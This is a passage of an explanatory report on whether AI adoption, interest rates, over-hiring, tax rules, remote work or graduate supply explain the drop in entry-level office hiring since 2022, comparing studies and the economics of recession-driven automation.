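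Employers' own answers fall between the two. The New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey in August 2026, and Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) gives the results. AI use had risen in a year from 40 to 61 percent of service firms, and from 26 to 51 percent of manufacturers. The service firms that used AI reported these changes to their workforces over the previous six months:

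| Response to AI | Share of service firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Retrained workers | Just over a third |
| Hired fewer people than they would have | About 15 percent |
| Hired more people | About 13 percent |
| Laid people off | 4 percent |

Layoffs were still rare but had become more common, up from only 1 percent reporting them a year earlier. Nearly equal shares of firms hired more and fewer people, but the effects on employment may not have cancelled out, because a bank that takes on 500 fewer graduates counts the same as a design studio that adds one AI specialist. The people hired because of AI may also be experienced specialists, while those not hired may be beginners. At the typical service firm that used AI, only 17 percent of workers used it, which makes a large effect on total employment unlikely so far.

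A later post on Liberty Street Economics found that small firms using AI were more likely than other small firms to expect to add staff over the next year, even after allowing for differences in the firm, its owner and its location. AI may not be the reason, since ambitious firms may be quicker both to hire and to try new tools.

### Why careful studies disagree

The main studies differ in the people they cover, the outcome they measure and the comparison they make.

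| Study | People | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time workers at ADP's clients, by age | Employment | More and less exposed occupations |
| Tucker | Ages 22 to 24 | Hires and employment | More and less exposed industries |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | Unemployment | Summer 2026 and earlier summers |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | All workers, and ages 22 to 25 | Unemployment and new job starts | Occupations with high and no observed exposure |
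| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers in 11 Danish occupations | Earnings, hours and employment | Users and non-users of chatbots |

The effect, if there is one, shrinks quickly with age. In the ADP records, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 17.9 points for ages 22 to 25, 4.8 points for ages 26 to 30, and close to zero after that. Grouping everyone under 35 together would therefore show a small effect, and including workers of all ages might show none.

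Exposure measures also differ in which occupations they count as exposed. The theoretical score can count a task as fully exposed even if people hardly use AI for it. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills and supplying prescription information to pharmacies, which they had not seen Claude do. Grouping occupations full of such tasks with heavily affected ones makes any difference between the exposed group and the rest look smaller. A measure of actual use avoids this problem but may pick out occupations whose workers like new technology, such as programmers, and those occupations have had other troubles since 2022. The choice of measure matters little in the ADP records, where young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent on the five alternative measures.

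Payroll records and surveys involve a similar trade-off. ADP's sample is large enough to follow 23-year-old customer-service workers from month to month, but its clients are not typical employers. The Current Population Survey represents the whole country, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found its results too noisy to settle the matter because it includes so few young people in each occupation, which means a real change may not show up as significant.

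In May 2026 economists writing on Liberty Street Economics found little sign that job postings had fallen further in occupations exposed to AI than in others since ChatGPT's release. Postings do not always distinguish entry-level jobs from those requiring several years' experience, so employers could be advertising as much as before while choosing older applicants. But if AI had sharply reduced the need for office workers of all ages, postings for exposed occupations should have dropped noticeably more.

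None of these studies finds mass layoffs or a general collapse in exposed occupations. Most of those that directly measure the hiring of young Americans find that it has weakened in exposed work, while experienced workers have been largely unaffected. The main disagreement is over the cause. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, most plausibly customer service and software, but the evidence is much better for 2025 and 2026 than for the first year after ChatGPT's release.

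An effect limited to beginners would also explain only a small part of the loss of office jobs. People aged 22 to 25 hold roughly 2.5 million of the 34 million jobs in office-based sectors, if their share is about the same as in the ADP sample. Even if all of them worked in exposed occupations and AI caused the entire 19 percent shortfall, that would account for about half a million jobs, or a little over a fifth of the 2.3 million that Axios finds missing.

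## Can interest rates, over-hiring or tax rules explain the fall instead?

Advertisements for the office jobs most exposed to AI started to fall in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have started the decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge probably explain much of the decline in 2022 and 2023. They may also explain part of the decline since then, because a hiring slowdown can keep shrinking the youngest group of workers for years. The 2022 tax rule on research costs looks like a minor cause, and remote work could be a larger one.

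### The case for interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument, published in January 2026, rests mainly on the fact that vacancies peaked just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates. Young people's employment fell later because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

They also doubt that companies could have replaced beginners with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and the business version, with stronger data protection, was released that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees were using AI to produce goods or services.

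There is little evidence that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. In an experiment described in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), employers who were shown evidence of what AI can do came to believe that it could automate more office work, but they did not change their hiring plans accordingly. GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022, before ChatGPT, but it only helped people write code and could not have affected legal or clerical jobs.

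Iscenko and Curto Millet suggest that AI-exposed occupations suffered most because these jobs are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They add that vacancies in these occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

The 2020 comparison only weakly supports an interest-rate explanation, since the Federal Reserve was cutting rates at the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found contrary evidence in payroll records, where hiring fell less in exposed jobs than in others during the pandemic. Employers may have taken down advertisements for office jobs quickly without cutting recruitment as much.

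### Why a hiring slowdown hurts the young

In Iscenko and Curto Millet's example of an ageing workforce, a one-year hiring freeze shrinks the 22-to-25 group by a quarter and leaves older groups the same size. The table shows the example over more years, assuming that everyone joins at 22 and stays until retirement. It also includes a milder case in which the occupation permanently hires a fifth fewer people.

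| Years after the change | One-year freeze: ages 22–25 | One-year freeze: ages 26–30 | A fifth fewer hires: ages 22–25 | A fifth fewer hires: ages 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | 0 | −5% | 0 |
| 2 | −25% | 0 | −10% | 0 |
| 4 | −25% | 0 | −20% | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −20% | −20% | −4% |
| 9 | 0 | −20% | −20% | −20% |

In the milder case, hiring drops once and then holds steady, yet the number of young workers keeps falling for four years. This weakens one argument against the cyclical explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat it as evidence against that explanation that the gap between exposed and other jobs was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked, but a constant shortfall in hiring since 2022 would also keep the gap widening. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent in a little over three and a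 half years. In the example, hiring about an eighth below normal would be enough to produce a fall of that size.

If hiring fell in 2022 and then stayed at that lower level, employment in the youngest group should have stopped shrinking by about now, and the losses should be starting to reach people in their late twenties. If young people's employment in exposed jobs keeps falling well into 2027, hiring must have weakened again, and the 2022 rate rises would be a poor explanation.

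The example also differs from what happened in that employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, whereas in the example it would stay flat. Some of that growth may come from people staying in their jobs longer or from a large group moving into that age range, but employers probably also kept recruiting experienced staff.

More importantly, ageing explains why the youngest group shrank, but not why it shrank more in AI-exposed occupations. If every occupation had cut hiring by the same proportion, the youngest group would have shrunk equally everywhere. Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation therefore still requires interest rates, or something else, to have reduced hiring most in exposed occupations.

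### A decline that may predate the rate rises

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that the decline started before ChatGPT's release. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) measures the gap in vacancies between occupations more and less exposed to AI in each quarter and compares it with the gap just before the release. It treats an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.2 out of 1 on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure.

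The gap was already opening before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing office workers, the gap should have opened after the release and kept growing. Junior and senior vacancies in highly exposed occupations also moved roughly in parallel, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had found. Both analyses use vacancy data from the company Lightcast, so their findings are not fully independent.

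A gap that opened before 2022 is also hard to attribute to interest rates, because the Federal Reserve did not raise them until March of that year. Frank and colleagues found similarly early trouble among graduates, using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of people starting highly exposed jobs with its share of people starting any job. For example, a class that made up 10 percent of people starting any job in a month and 12 percent of those starting highly exposed jobs would score +20 percent.

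The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths, with high scores in the first months after graduation. The class of 2021 scored lower in its first few months, well before interest rates rose and before ChatGPT came out.

One possible reason is that both comparisons are relative. In 2021 restaurants, shops and warehouses were recruiting heavily as the economy reopened, so exposed jobs could decline relative to others even if office hiring did not fall. The class of 2021 had also spent much of its time at university under pandemic restrictions. Either way, the pandemic could have started the divergence, and interest rates could then have made it worse.

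### Are exposed jobs sensitive to interest rates?

In February 2026 the Stanford team replied to the Google economists in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The team repeated its finding that occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, then split occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity. In both halves, young people's employment fell further in the jobs most exposed to AI than in the average job.

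Both sides cite research by Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), who estimated in *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* how unemployment in 32 groups of American occupations responded to unexpected rate rises between 1978 and early 2019. Unemployment rose in most groups, with the largest rise among transport workers and hardly any among medical staff. The researchers then looked for features of the work that predicted a larger rise.

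| Type of work | Does unemployment rise more after a rate rise? |
|---|---|
| Work that needs little face-to-face contact or presence on site | Yes, clearly |
| Manual work | Yes, clearly |
| Routine work that follows set rules | Yes, but the evidence is weak |
| Abstract problem-solving | No clear difference |

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Zens and colleagues' paper as evidence that rate rises disproportionately hurt workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But the paper defines those tasks as the routine ones that older computers and robots could do, whereas today's AI exposure scores are also high for programmers and analysts, whose work is largely abstract. The paper's estimates favour the Stanford team's position on whether AI-exposed jobs are the rate-sensitive ones.

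The finding about work that people can do from anywhere supports the Google economists' argument better, since a lot of office work is of this kind. Zens and colleagues suggest that when borrowing costs rise, firms look for cheaper workers, possibly abroad. They also found that unemployment takes three years or more to adjust fully to a change in interest rates, so the rate rises of 2022 and 2023 could still have been reducing office employment in 2025.

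Neither side can get a precise answer from this research, because it measures unemployment rather than hiring, does not separate young workers from old, and averages over four decades in which software companies were mostly a small part of the economy. A long period of low interest rates may have made technology firms unusually dependent on cheap funding by 2022.

Frank and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation on recent data. They used monthly unemployment-insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in each broad occupation would be claiming benefits. They then related that risk to AI exposure and the Federal Reserve's policy rate. In one version of their model, the risk in a fully exposed occupation, as a fraction of the risk in an unexposed one, is:

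Relative risk = 10^(−0.467 + 0.075 × r)

At a policy rate of zero, workers in the exposed occupation have a 66 percent lower risk of claiming benefits. At 5 percent, their risk is only 19 percent lower. Exposed workers therefore lost most of their usual advantage as rates rose.

If the model leaves out this link between exposure and interest rates, the estimated relative risk in exposed occupations rises by about 80 percent after ChatGPT's release. When the link is included, the effect specific to exposed occupations after the release is no longer statistically significant.

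This is good evidence that a simple before-and-after comparison around ChatGPT's release can mislead, but it is weak evidence that interest rates were the cause. The policy rate was above 3 percent in only two months before the release, so the model can barely separate the effect of high rates from that of the period after it, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge. Rates were also near zero for most of 2020 and 2021, when lockdowns put many waiters and builders out of work while office staff could work from home. Part of the apparent link between low rates and safe office jobs must therefore come from the pandemic.

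The claims data are also a poor measure of entry-level hiring. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so such hiring could collapse without changing the figures. And claims in exposed occupations were unusually low in early 2022, so an early rise from that point is less surprising.

The Stanford team's best evidence about timing is still its comparison within firms, which shows the relative decline among young workers starting in 2024 and reaching about 16 percent by October 2025. If a bank cuts all recruitment because borrowing is expensive, the comparison excludes that overall cut and measures only the difference between the bank's jobs that are exposed to AI and those that aren't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall.

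That concession brings the two sides closer. Iscenko and Curto Millet are persuasive about 2022 and early 2023, when few firms had AI tools that could replace anyone. The comparison within firms suggests a cause more specific to jobs exposed to AI from 2024, although the estimates became less stable when the Stanford team improved its data. High interest rates could still contribute, because a company that postpones a new product needs fewer developers but just as many security guards.

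### Construction as a test

Construction is sensitive to interest rates but barely exposed to AI, so it can help to separate their effects. On the AI exposure measure that Frank and colleagues use, construction has the lowest score of any broad occupation group (0.07) and computing has the highest (0.74). If high rates explain the weak demand for office workers, demand for construction workers should be weak too.

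Housebuilding is a fairer test of the effect of interest rates than construction as a whole, because data centres have kept total construction employment growing despite high borrowing costs, and especially because most homebuyers need a mortgage. Employment at housebuilders and residential trade contractors fell 2 percent between November 2023 and October 2026, from about 3.32 million to 3.25 million.

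Total employment in office-based sectors has fallen by about 2 percent since its peak in late 2022 or early 2023. The strength of construction does not rule out interest rates as the main reason, because data-centre building hides the weakness that higher rates would be expected to cause there.

Housebuilding also shows that a rate-driven slump can outlast the peak in rates. Residential contractors were still cutting jobs in the year to October 2026, partly because mortgage rates depend on long-term borrowing costs, which need not fall when the Federal Reserve cuts its short-term rate. So the incomplete recovery in office hiring does not by itself show that AI is holding it down.

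The size of the office decline is harder to explain. If office employment is less sensitive to rates than housebuilding employment, as the earlier estimates suggest, office sectors should have lost a smaller share of their jobs, especially since they had been growing steadily before the pandemic. Immigration enforcement may also have reduced housebuilding employment, in which case rates account for less than the full 2 percent fall there. Something besides interest rates has probably been reducing office employment, but this test can't show whether it was AI.

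### Did companies simply hire too many people?

Some fall in software hiring was inevitable after the surge of early 2022. Over-hiring can also push hiring below normal for a while, because a company with surplus staff does not need to replace people who leave.

Suppose a company needs 1,000 developers, loses 10 percent of its developers a year, and ends 2021 with 1,200. It would get back to 1,000 in a little under two years if it stopped hiring, or in just over three if it hired at half its normal rate. Fewer people quit in a weak job market, so the surplus lasts longer. If only 6 percent left each year, a complete hiring freeze would take about three years to clear the surplus.

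Over-hiring can explain why software vacancies fell below their pre-pandemic level in 2023 and stayed there for some time. It explains less well why they were still more than a quarter below that level in mid-2026, because by then most companies should no longer have had surplus staff from 2021.

The end of the pandemic boom also explains only part of the fall among young workers, because their relative employment in the most exposed occupations is now about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. Over-hiring could still have contributed to that shortfall. The extra people hired at 23 in 2021 were 28 by 2026, so a company could have the right number of staff overall but too many in their late twenties and too few beginners. If so, employment of people aged 26 to 30 should have grown faster in exposed occupations than in others. But in the payroll records it grew about 5 points more slowly, although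 that difference could be due to chance. The gap among the youngest workers also remains when the Stanford team excludes technology firms, where over-hiring was most notorious.

### The 2022 tax rule

Until 2022, American companies could deduct the full cost of research from their taxable profits in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction for research done in the United States over five years, with only 10 percent allowed in the first. The rule, known as Section 174, counts software development as research, so it applied to developers' salaries.

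The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a software company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in labour costs. The company made no profit in 2022 but could deduct only $100,000 of its labour costs, so it owed tax on $900,000. The table continues the example, assuming revenue and costs stay the same every year.

| Year under the rule | Deduction allowed | Taxable profit | Tax at 21 percent |
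|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

A company that never makes a profit pays $525,000 in tax over five years. A large, profitable company can absorb the bill, but a small one may have to borrow or lay someone off. Thomson Reuters quotes a letter in which small-business owners said many of them had frozen hiring or suspended projects because of the rule. They were lobbying for its repeal, but the cash problem they described was real.

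The tax change forced companies to postpone more than $59 billion in tax benefits, according to SIEPR. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024) found that affected companies' cash taxes rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points as a share of profits. In the first year, the most research-intensive firms cut research spending by $12.2 billion. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2024) reports that affected research-intensive firms cut research spending by 3.8 percent more than similar unaffected firms.

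Quartz links the rule to the loss of half a million technology jobs, but the estimated cuts in research spending are too small to explain that. Even if the whole $12.2 billion had gone on developers costing $200,000 a year each, it would have paid for only 61,000. Research budgets also pay for laboratories, equipment and drug trials, so the number of developers must be much lower. The estimate leaves out some smaller companies, where the effect on hiring may have been stronger. Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment.

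The tax rule is also too narrow to explain why young people have lost ground in customer service and clerical work. In software, it could partly explain the timing of the fall, since it took effect two months before the Federal Reserve started raising rates.

A 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. If losing that deduction had been the main cause of the software slump, hiring should have clearly picked up after the law passed in July 2025. Software vacancies have risen, but the rise began before then, and the number of software engineers hired each year was still falling in April 2026. The law may have had little effect partly because the extra tax on a company with steady costs was already shrinking, as the table shows.

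### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work is a stronger rival explanation to AI because it affects nearly the same jobs. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between how exposed occupations are to AI and how suitable they are for working from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom.

Supervising beginners may take longer when they work remotely. Suppose a junior analyst does half as much work as a senior one, and takes up 20 percent of a senior colleague's time in the office or 30 percent remotely. Hiring the junior adds 30 percent of a senior analyst's output in the office but only 20 percent remotely. The junior may also learn more slowly at home, which would make training less worthwhile for the employer.

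Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million vacancies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. AI exposure and suitability for remote work, taken separately, predicted similar falls in the share of hires going to junior staff. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became undetectable. They estimate that by 2025 the share of new hires going to senior rather than junior staff had risen by about five percentage points for financial analysts relative to construction carpenters.

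Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that did not. This makes it less likely that suitability for remote work is just another way of measuring exposure to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's result in their own payroll records, following the same method as closely as possible, but AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. One difference is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. Only by the second definition would a 30-year-old who changes career and takes a junior post count as a junior.

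The remote-work explanation predicts that firms will choose experienced staff over beginners, but not that office employment as a whole will stop growing. It also describes a lasting change rather than a cyclical one. If firms have permanently reorganised around remote work and find beginners harder to train, cheaper borrowing will not bring all the junior jobs back, even if AI played no part in their loss.

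Remote work could also make offshoring easier, since a company that has learned to manage developers in another city can manage them in another country. Zens and colleagues found that rate rises hit offshorable work hardest, which is consistent with this. But young people's employment has also weakened in exposed jobs that are mostly done on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so offshoring cannot fully explain the fall. Tax law has also discouraged offshoring. According to the Tax Foundation, companies can deduct the cost of research at home immediately but must still spread the deduction for research abroad over 15 years.

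### Are there too many graduates?

The cobweb model predicts a glut of graduates after the hiring boom of 2021. Such a glut should have put more young people in AI-exposed jobs and lowered their pay. In the payroll records, their employment fell instead, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and young hires' starting pay. Both findings suggest weaker demand rather than extra supply, although base pay may be slow to adjust.

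Frank and colleagues found a larger change in pay, using salaries that the data company Revelio Labs estimated from job titles and other information. Before December 2022, graduates whose first jobs were more exposed to AI tended to earn more. That premium has since shrunk by about 70 percent. Either a glut of applicants or a fall in demand for the work could have caused this.

After ChatGPT's release, the class of 2022 was under-represented in most better-paid jobs, whether or not AI could do much of the work. A general problem in the graduate market would fit that pattern better than AI alone. The cause could be a larger supply of graduates, weaker skills after the pandemic or lower demand.

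Frank and colleagues used course syllabuses to estimate how much each degree covered tasks that AI can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose degrees covered more of these tasks found their first jobs slightly sooner than others. If AI had made their skills worthless, they should have had the most trouble finding work. The syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier, and stronger students may choose such degrees, but the result still gives students little reason to avoid a subject just because AI can do some of the work it covers.

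## Can a downturn be both cyclical and structural?

Interest rates and AI could both explain the fall in office hiring, although the debate mostly treats them as rival explanations. Economists had a similar debate in the 1980s, and later research suggests that companies make many of their lasting changes during slumps. If so, high interest rates could have started a decline that turns out to be permanent, and AI's largest effect on office jobs may come in the next recession.

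### Shifts between sectors or a general slump?

In 1982 the economist David Lilien argued that shifts in demand between sectors caused at least half of the cyclical variation in American unemployment since the Second World War. When demand moves from factories to services, factory workers lose their jobs at once but need time to find others, so unemployment rises even if total demand for labour has not changed. As evidence, he pointed out that unemployment tended to be high when some sectors were growing much faster than others.

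Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, replied that an ordinary recession produces the same pattern if slow-growing sectors are also the most sensitive to the economy. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Service employment normally grows by 3 percent a year and loses half a point of growth for each point the economy falls below its trend. Manufacturing employment normally grows by 1 percent and loses 1.5 points for the same shortfall.

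| Economic growth | Services jobs | Manufacturing jobs | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points above trend | +3.75% | +3.25% | 0.5 |
| On trend | +3% | +1% | 2 |
| 3 points below trend | +1.5% | −3.5% | 5 |

The gap widens in the recession even though customers have not switched from goods to services. In American data for 1949 to 1980, sectors that grew more slowly over the long run tended to be more sensitive to the business cycle.

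Abraham and Katz used job vacancies to tell the two explanations apart. If demand shifts to services, service firms advertise jobs that former factory workers can't yet fill, so vacancies and unemployment rise together. In a general slump, companies advertise less, so vacancies fall as unemployment rises.

The United States had no regular national count of vacancies then, so Abraham and Katz used an index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 newspapers, divided by total employment. They estimated that when the spread of growth rates across sectors was one standard deviation wider, unemployment was about 0.7 percentage points higher and there were about 9 percent fewer advertisements. British vacancy figures for 1961 to 1981 gave a similar result. They concluded that general slumps caused most of the swings in unemployment.

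Later studies partly supported Lilien's idea. *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* measured shifts between industries by how far their stock-market returns diverged. It attributed about 40 percent of American unemployment, on average, to these shifts, but found that general slumps better explained much of the year-to-year change. Kazamaki Ottersten (1994), in *Sectoral Employment Shifts and Unemployment*, found some evidence for Lilien's idea in Sweden, though it weakened after an adjustment for labour-market support.

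American vacancies have fallen since 2022 while unemployment has risen slightly. By Abraham and Katz's test, that looks more like weak demand than a simple shift from offices to building sites, which should have raised vacancies. But the test cannot separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. If an insurer automates its invoice entry and keeps the savings, it advertises fewer clerical jobs and no other jobs are immediately advertised in their place, so vacancies fall as they would in a slump.

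### Job losses that come in steps

In the 2010s, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied when routine jobs, such as filing or operating a machine, disappear. They sorted occupations by the kind of tasks involved, then tracked employment in each group through recessions and recoveries.

About nine-tenths of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared during or close to recessions. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, add that the recoveries of this period were jobless only in the middle-skill occupations that Jaimovich and Siu studied. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, report that American employment grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after a recession before 1990, but by just under 1 percent in the same period after more recent recessions.

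Suppose an occupation with 1,000 workers loses a tenth of its workforce in each recession and stays the same size in between. With a recession every ten years, it has 810 workers after two decades. A steady loss of 1 percent a year would leave almost the same number. But anyone who looked at the first occupation during an expansion would see no sign of automation.

*The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* supports this account with a different method. It grouped occupations by how their employment moved between 1976 and 2013, without deciding in advance which were routine. The two resulting groups roughly matched routine and non-routine work, and employment patterns in both changed around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly faster after each of the next three recessions.

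Abraham and Katz's objection applies here too, because declining occupations may just be more sensitive to recessions. If that were the only cause, jobs would fall sharply but should return when the economy recovers. The failure to recover is therefore better evidence of structural change than the size of the fall.

### Why would a company wait for a slump?

A company that could save money by automating may still have reason to wait for a slump, because reorganising disrupts work and the disruption costs more when business is good. Suppose new software would save an insurer $500,000 over its lifetime, but installing it would halve the number of claims staff can process during the first two months. The delays might cost $800,000 in lost business during a boom, but almost nothing in a slump, when half the staff have little to do.

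Hershbein and Kahn describe related theories in which managers focus more on growth in good times and on efficiency in bad times, or in which recessions close older, less productive firms and make room for newer ones. Layoffs are also easier to justify when sales are falling. An employer who dismisses people while profits are rising risks angering the remaining staff, who may fear for their own jobs. Recessions also make it harder for employers to shrink their workforce without layoffs, because fewer people quit.

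Companies have a strong reason to put off buying new technology in a slump, when money is scarcer. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of information technology rises and falls with the economy, as the use of other capital does. A shortage of money may limit AI adoption less, because companies can rent AI by the month. A company could also adopt AI while business is good, keep its staff, and cut jobs only when sales fall.

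### What employers asked for after 2007

Hershbein and Kahn looked for direct evidence of restructuring in nearly 100 million American job advertisements, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared 381 metropolitan areas by how badly the recession of 2007 to 2009 should have hurt them, given the industries they had before it. Using this prediction instead of actual job losses reduces the influence of other local changes, such as people moving in or out.

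The main comparison is between an area hit harder than 90% of the others and one hit less hard than 90%. Relative to 2007, job advertisements in the harder-hit area became about 5 percentage points more likely to require a particular level of education or experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to require computer or analytical skills. Most of the difference remained in 2015, even though employment and unemployment in the two areas had largely converged by then.

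The companies that raised their requirements early in the recovery accounted for most of the lasting difference. Companies that invested more in computers and other equipment were also more likely to raise requirements, as one would expect if they were reorganising around technology.

Employers might also ask for more simply because a recession gives them plenty of applicants. If so, they should ask for less as workers become scarce, and Modestino and Shoag found that many did. They used the American fracking boom, which drew workers away from other industries, as a natural experiment. Employers in industries unconnected to fracking lowered their requirements, and the researchers concluded that tighter labour markets had reversed much of the rise in education and experience requirements. Hershbein and Kahn's comparison between areas adjusts for the supply of skilled workers, but it uses only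 one year of data from before the recession. The increase was probably only partly temporary.

Their results also differ between factories and offices. In harder-hit areas, layoffs of routine factory workers rose sharply and their employment stayed low, but job requirements hardly changed. Routine office occupations, such as clerical and sales work, had no relative loss of employment, while their requirements rose and their pay grew modestly.

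The recession therefore seems to have changed routine office jobs more than it removed them. That could still shut out beginners, since employers wanted experience, among other things. If a company kept the same number of administrators but stopped accepting applicants without three years' experience, the change would not show up in total employment.

### Other countries do not show the same pattern

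Computers and industrial robots spread through all rich economies, so if technology alone caused jobless recoveries, such recoveries should have appeared outside the United States too. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 countries, including the United States, between 1970 and 2011. They compared recoveries before and after 1985, for whole economies and for 28 industries in each country.

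Across these countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Routine-intensive industries did not fall further behind either. The table shows how growth in hours worked changed after 1985 in an industry one standard deviation more routine-intensive than average, compared with the average industry.

| Year | All 17 countries, points | United States, points |
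|---|---|---|
| Recession year | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| First year after | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Second year after | +0.2 | −0.7 |

Only the American figure for the first year after a recession is statistically distinguishable from zero. Graetz and Michaels therefore confirm that routine-intensive industries in the United States had weaker recoveries after 1985, but cast doubt on whether technology alone was enough to cause this. Even the American evidence is incomplete, because they found no sign that workers with mid-level qualifications had suffered disproportionately in routine-intensive industries.

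The study uses yearly data and classifies industries rather than occupations, so it could miss short-lived changes or changes in particular jobs. One alternative measure, the share of information technology in an industry's capital, gave some evidence of slower job growth across the countries in the first year of recovery. But most of the results are consistent with each other.

Graetz and Michaels mention possible reasons why the United States differs, including the decline of its unions, longer unemployment benefits during recessions, and the way American companies use technology. If weaker unions are part of the reason, automation may come in bursts where companies can easily dismiss people and more gradually elsewhere. An American recession that removed many office jobs would then be a poor guide to what would happen in Germany or France.

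### Goldman's estimates

In October 2026 Joseph Briggs, who leads global economics research at Goldman Sachs, looked for the same pattern over a longer period. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs was stable during expansions and fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without returning to its earlier level (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

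Briggs also studied 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted. 赵 lists them in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, and many are office jobs, such as file clerks, typists, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by an average of about 25 percent in the five years after the technology arrived. It fell most among photo processors, by nearly 60 percent, as digital cameras spread.

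Employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment by three points would go with an extra fall of about 12 percent. Some of that fall would happen without automation, since one more point of unemployment usually means about 1 percent fewer people in work. Goldman also chose occupations in which technology had greatly reduced the need for workers, so they are closer to a worst case for jobs exposed to AI than to a typical one.

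Goldman's forecast that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers starts from an assumption that it will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. Displacement here means that people lose or leave their existing jobs, not that employers never hire them. In past data, each 1 percent rise in productivity from new technology led to cumulative job losses of up to 0.6 percent and reduced hiring by about 0.2 percent. The calculation is:

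Workers displaced = 15 × 0.6 = 9 percent

Reduced hiring = 15 × 0.2 = 3 percent

The result depends on the assumed productivity gain. A 5 percent gain would imply that AI displaces 3 percent of workers. Goldman also assumes that a relationship estimated from earlier, mostly smaller changes will hold for a much larger one. The outcome for workers might be better or worse than that relationship predicts, depending on how quickly AI creates new work and whether it can do that work too.

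In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, put the share at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. The assumed productivity gain has not changed since then, so the increase to 9 percent does not come from greater optimism about AI's effect on productivity. According to Fortune (2026), Briggs and Dong estimated in January 2026 that AI could automate a quarter of all work hours, so even under the higher forecast most of the affected workers would keep their jobs.

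Most displaced workers would also find other work. In the historical data, a 1 percent productivity gain raised unemployment by at most 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and the effect faded in about two years. The rise in unemployment could therefore depend as much on when AI's gains arrive as on their total size. If they arrived evenly over a decade, unemployment might be about a point higher than otherwise at any one time. If half of them arrived during a single recession, the same relationship implies that unemployment would rise 2 to 3 points more than it normally does in a recession.

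A downturn that is both cyclical and structural would also matter for individual workers. Those who lose jobs to technology already take longer to recover than other displaced workers. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman found that a recession widens this gap by about three weeks of unemployment. Goldman also found that a recession raises their relative risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force by about five percentage points each.

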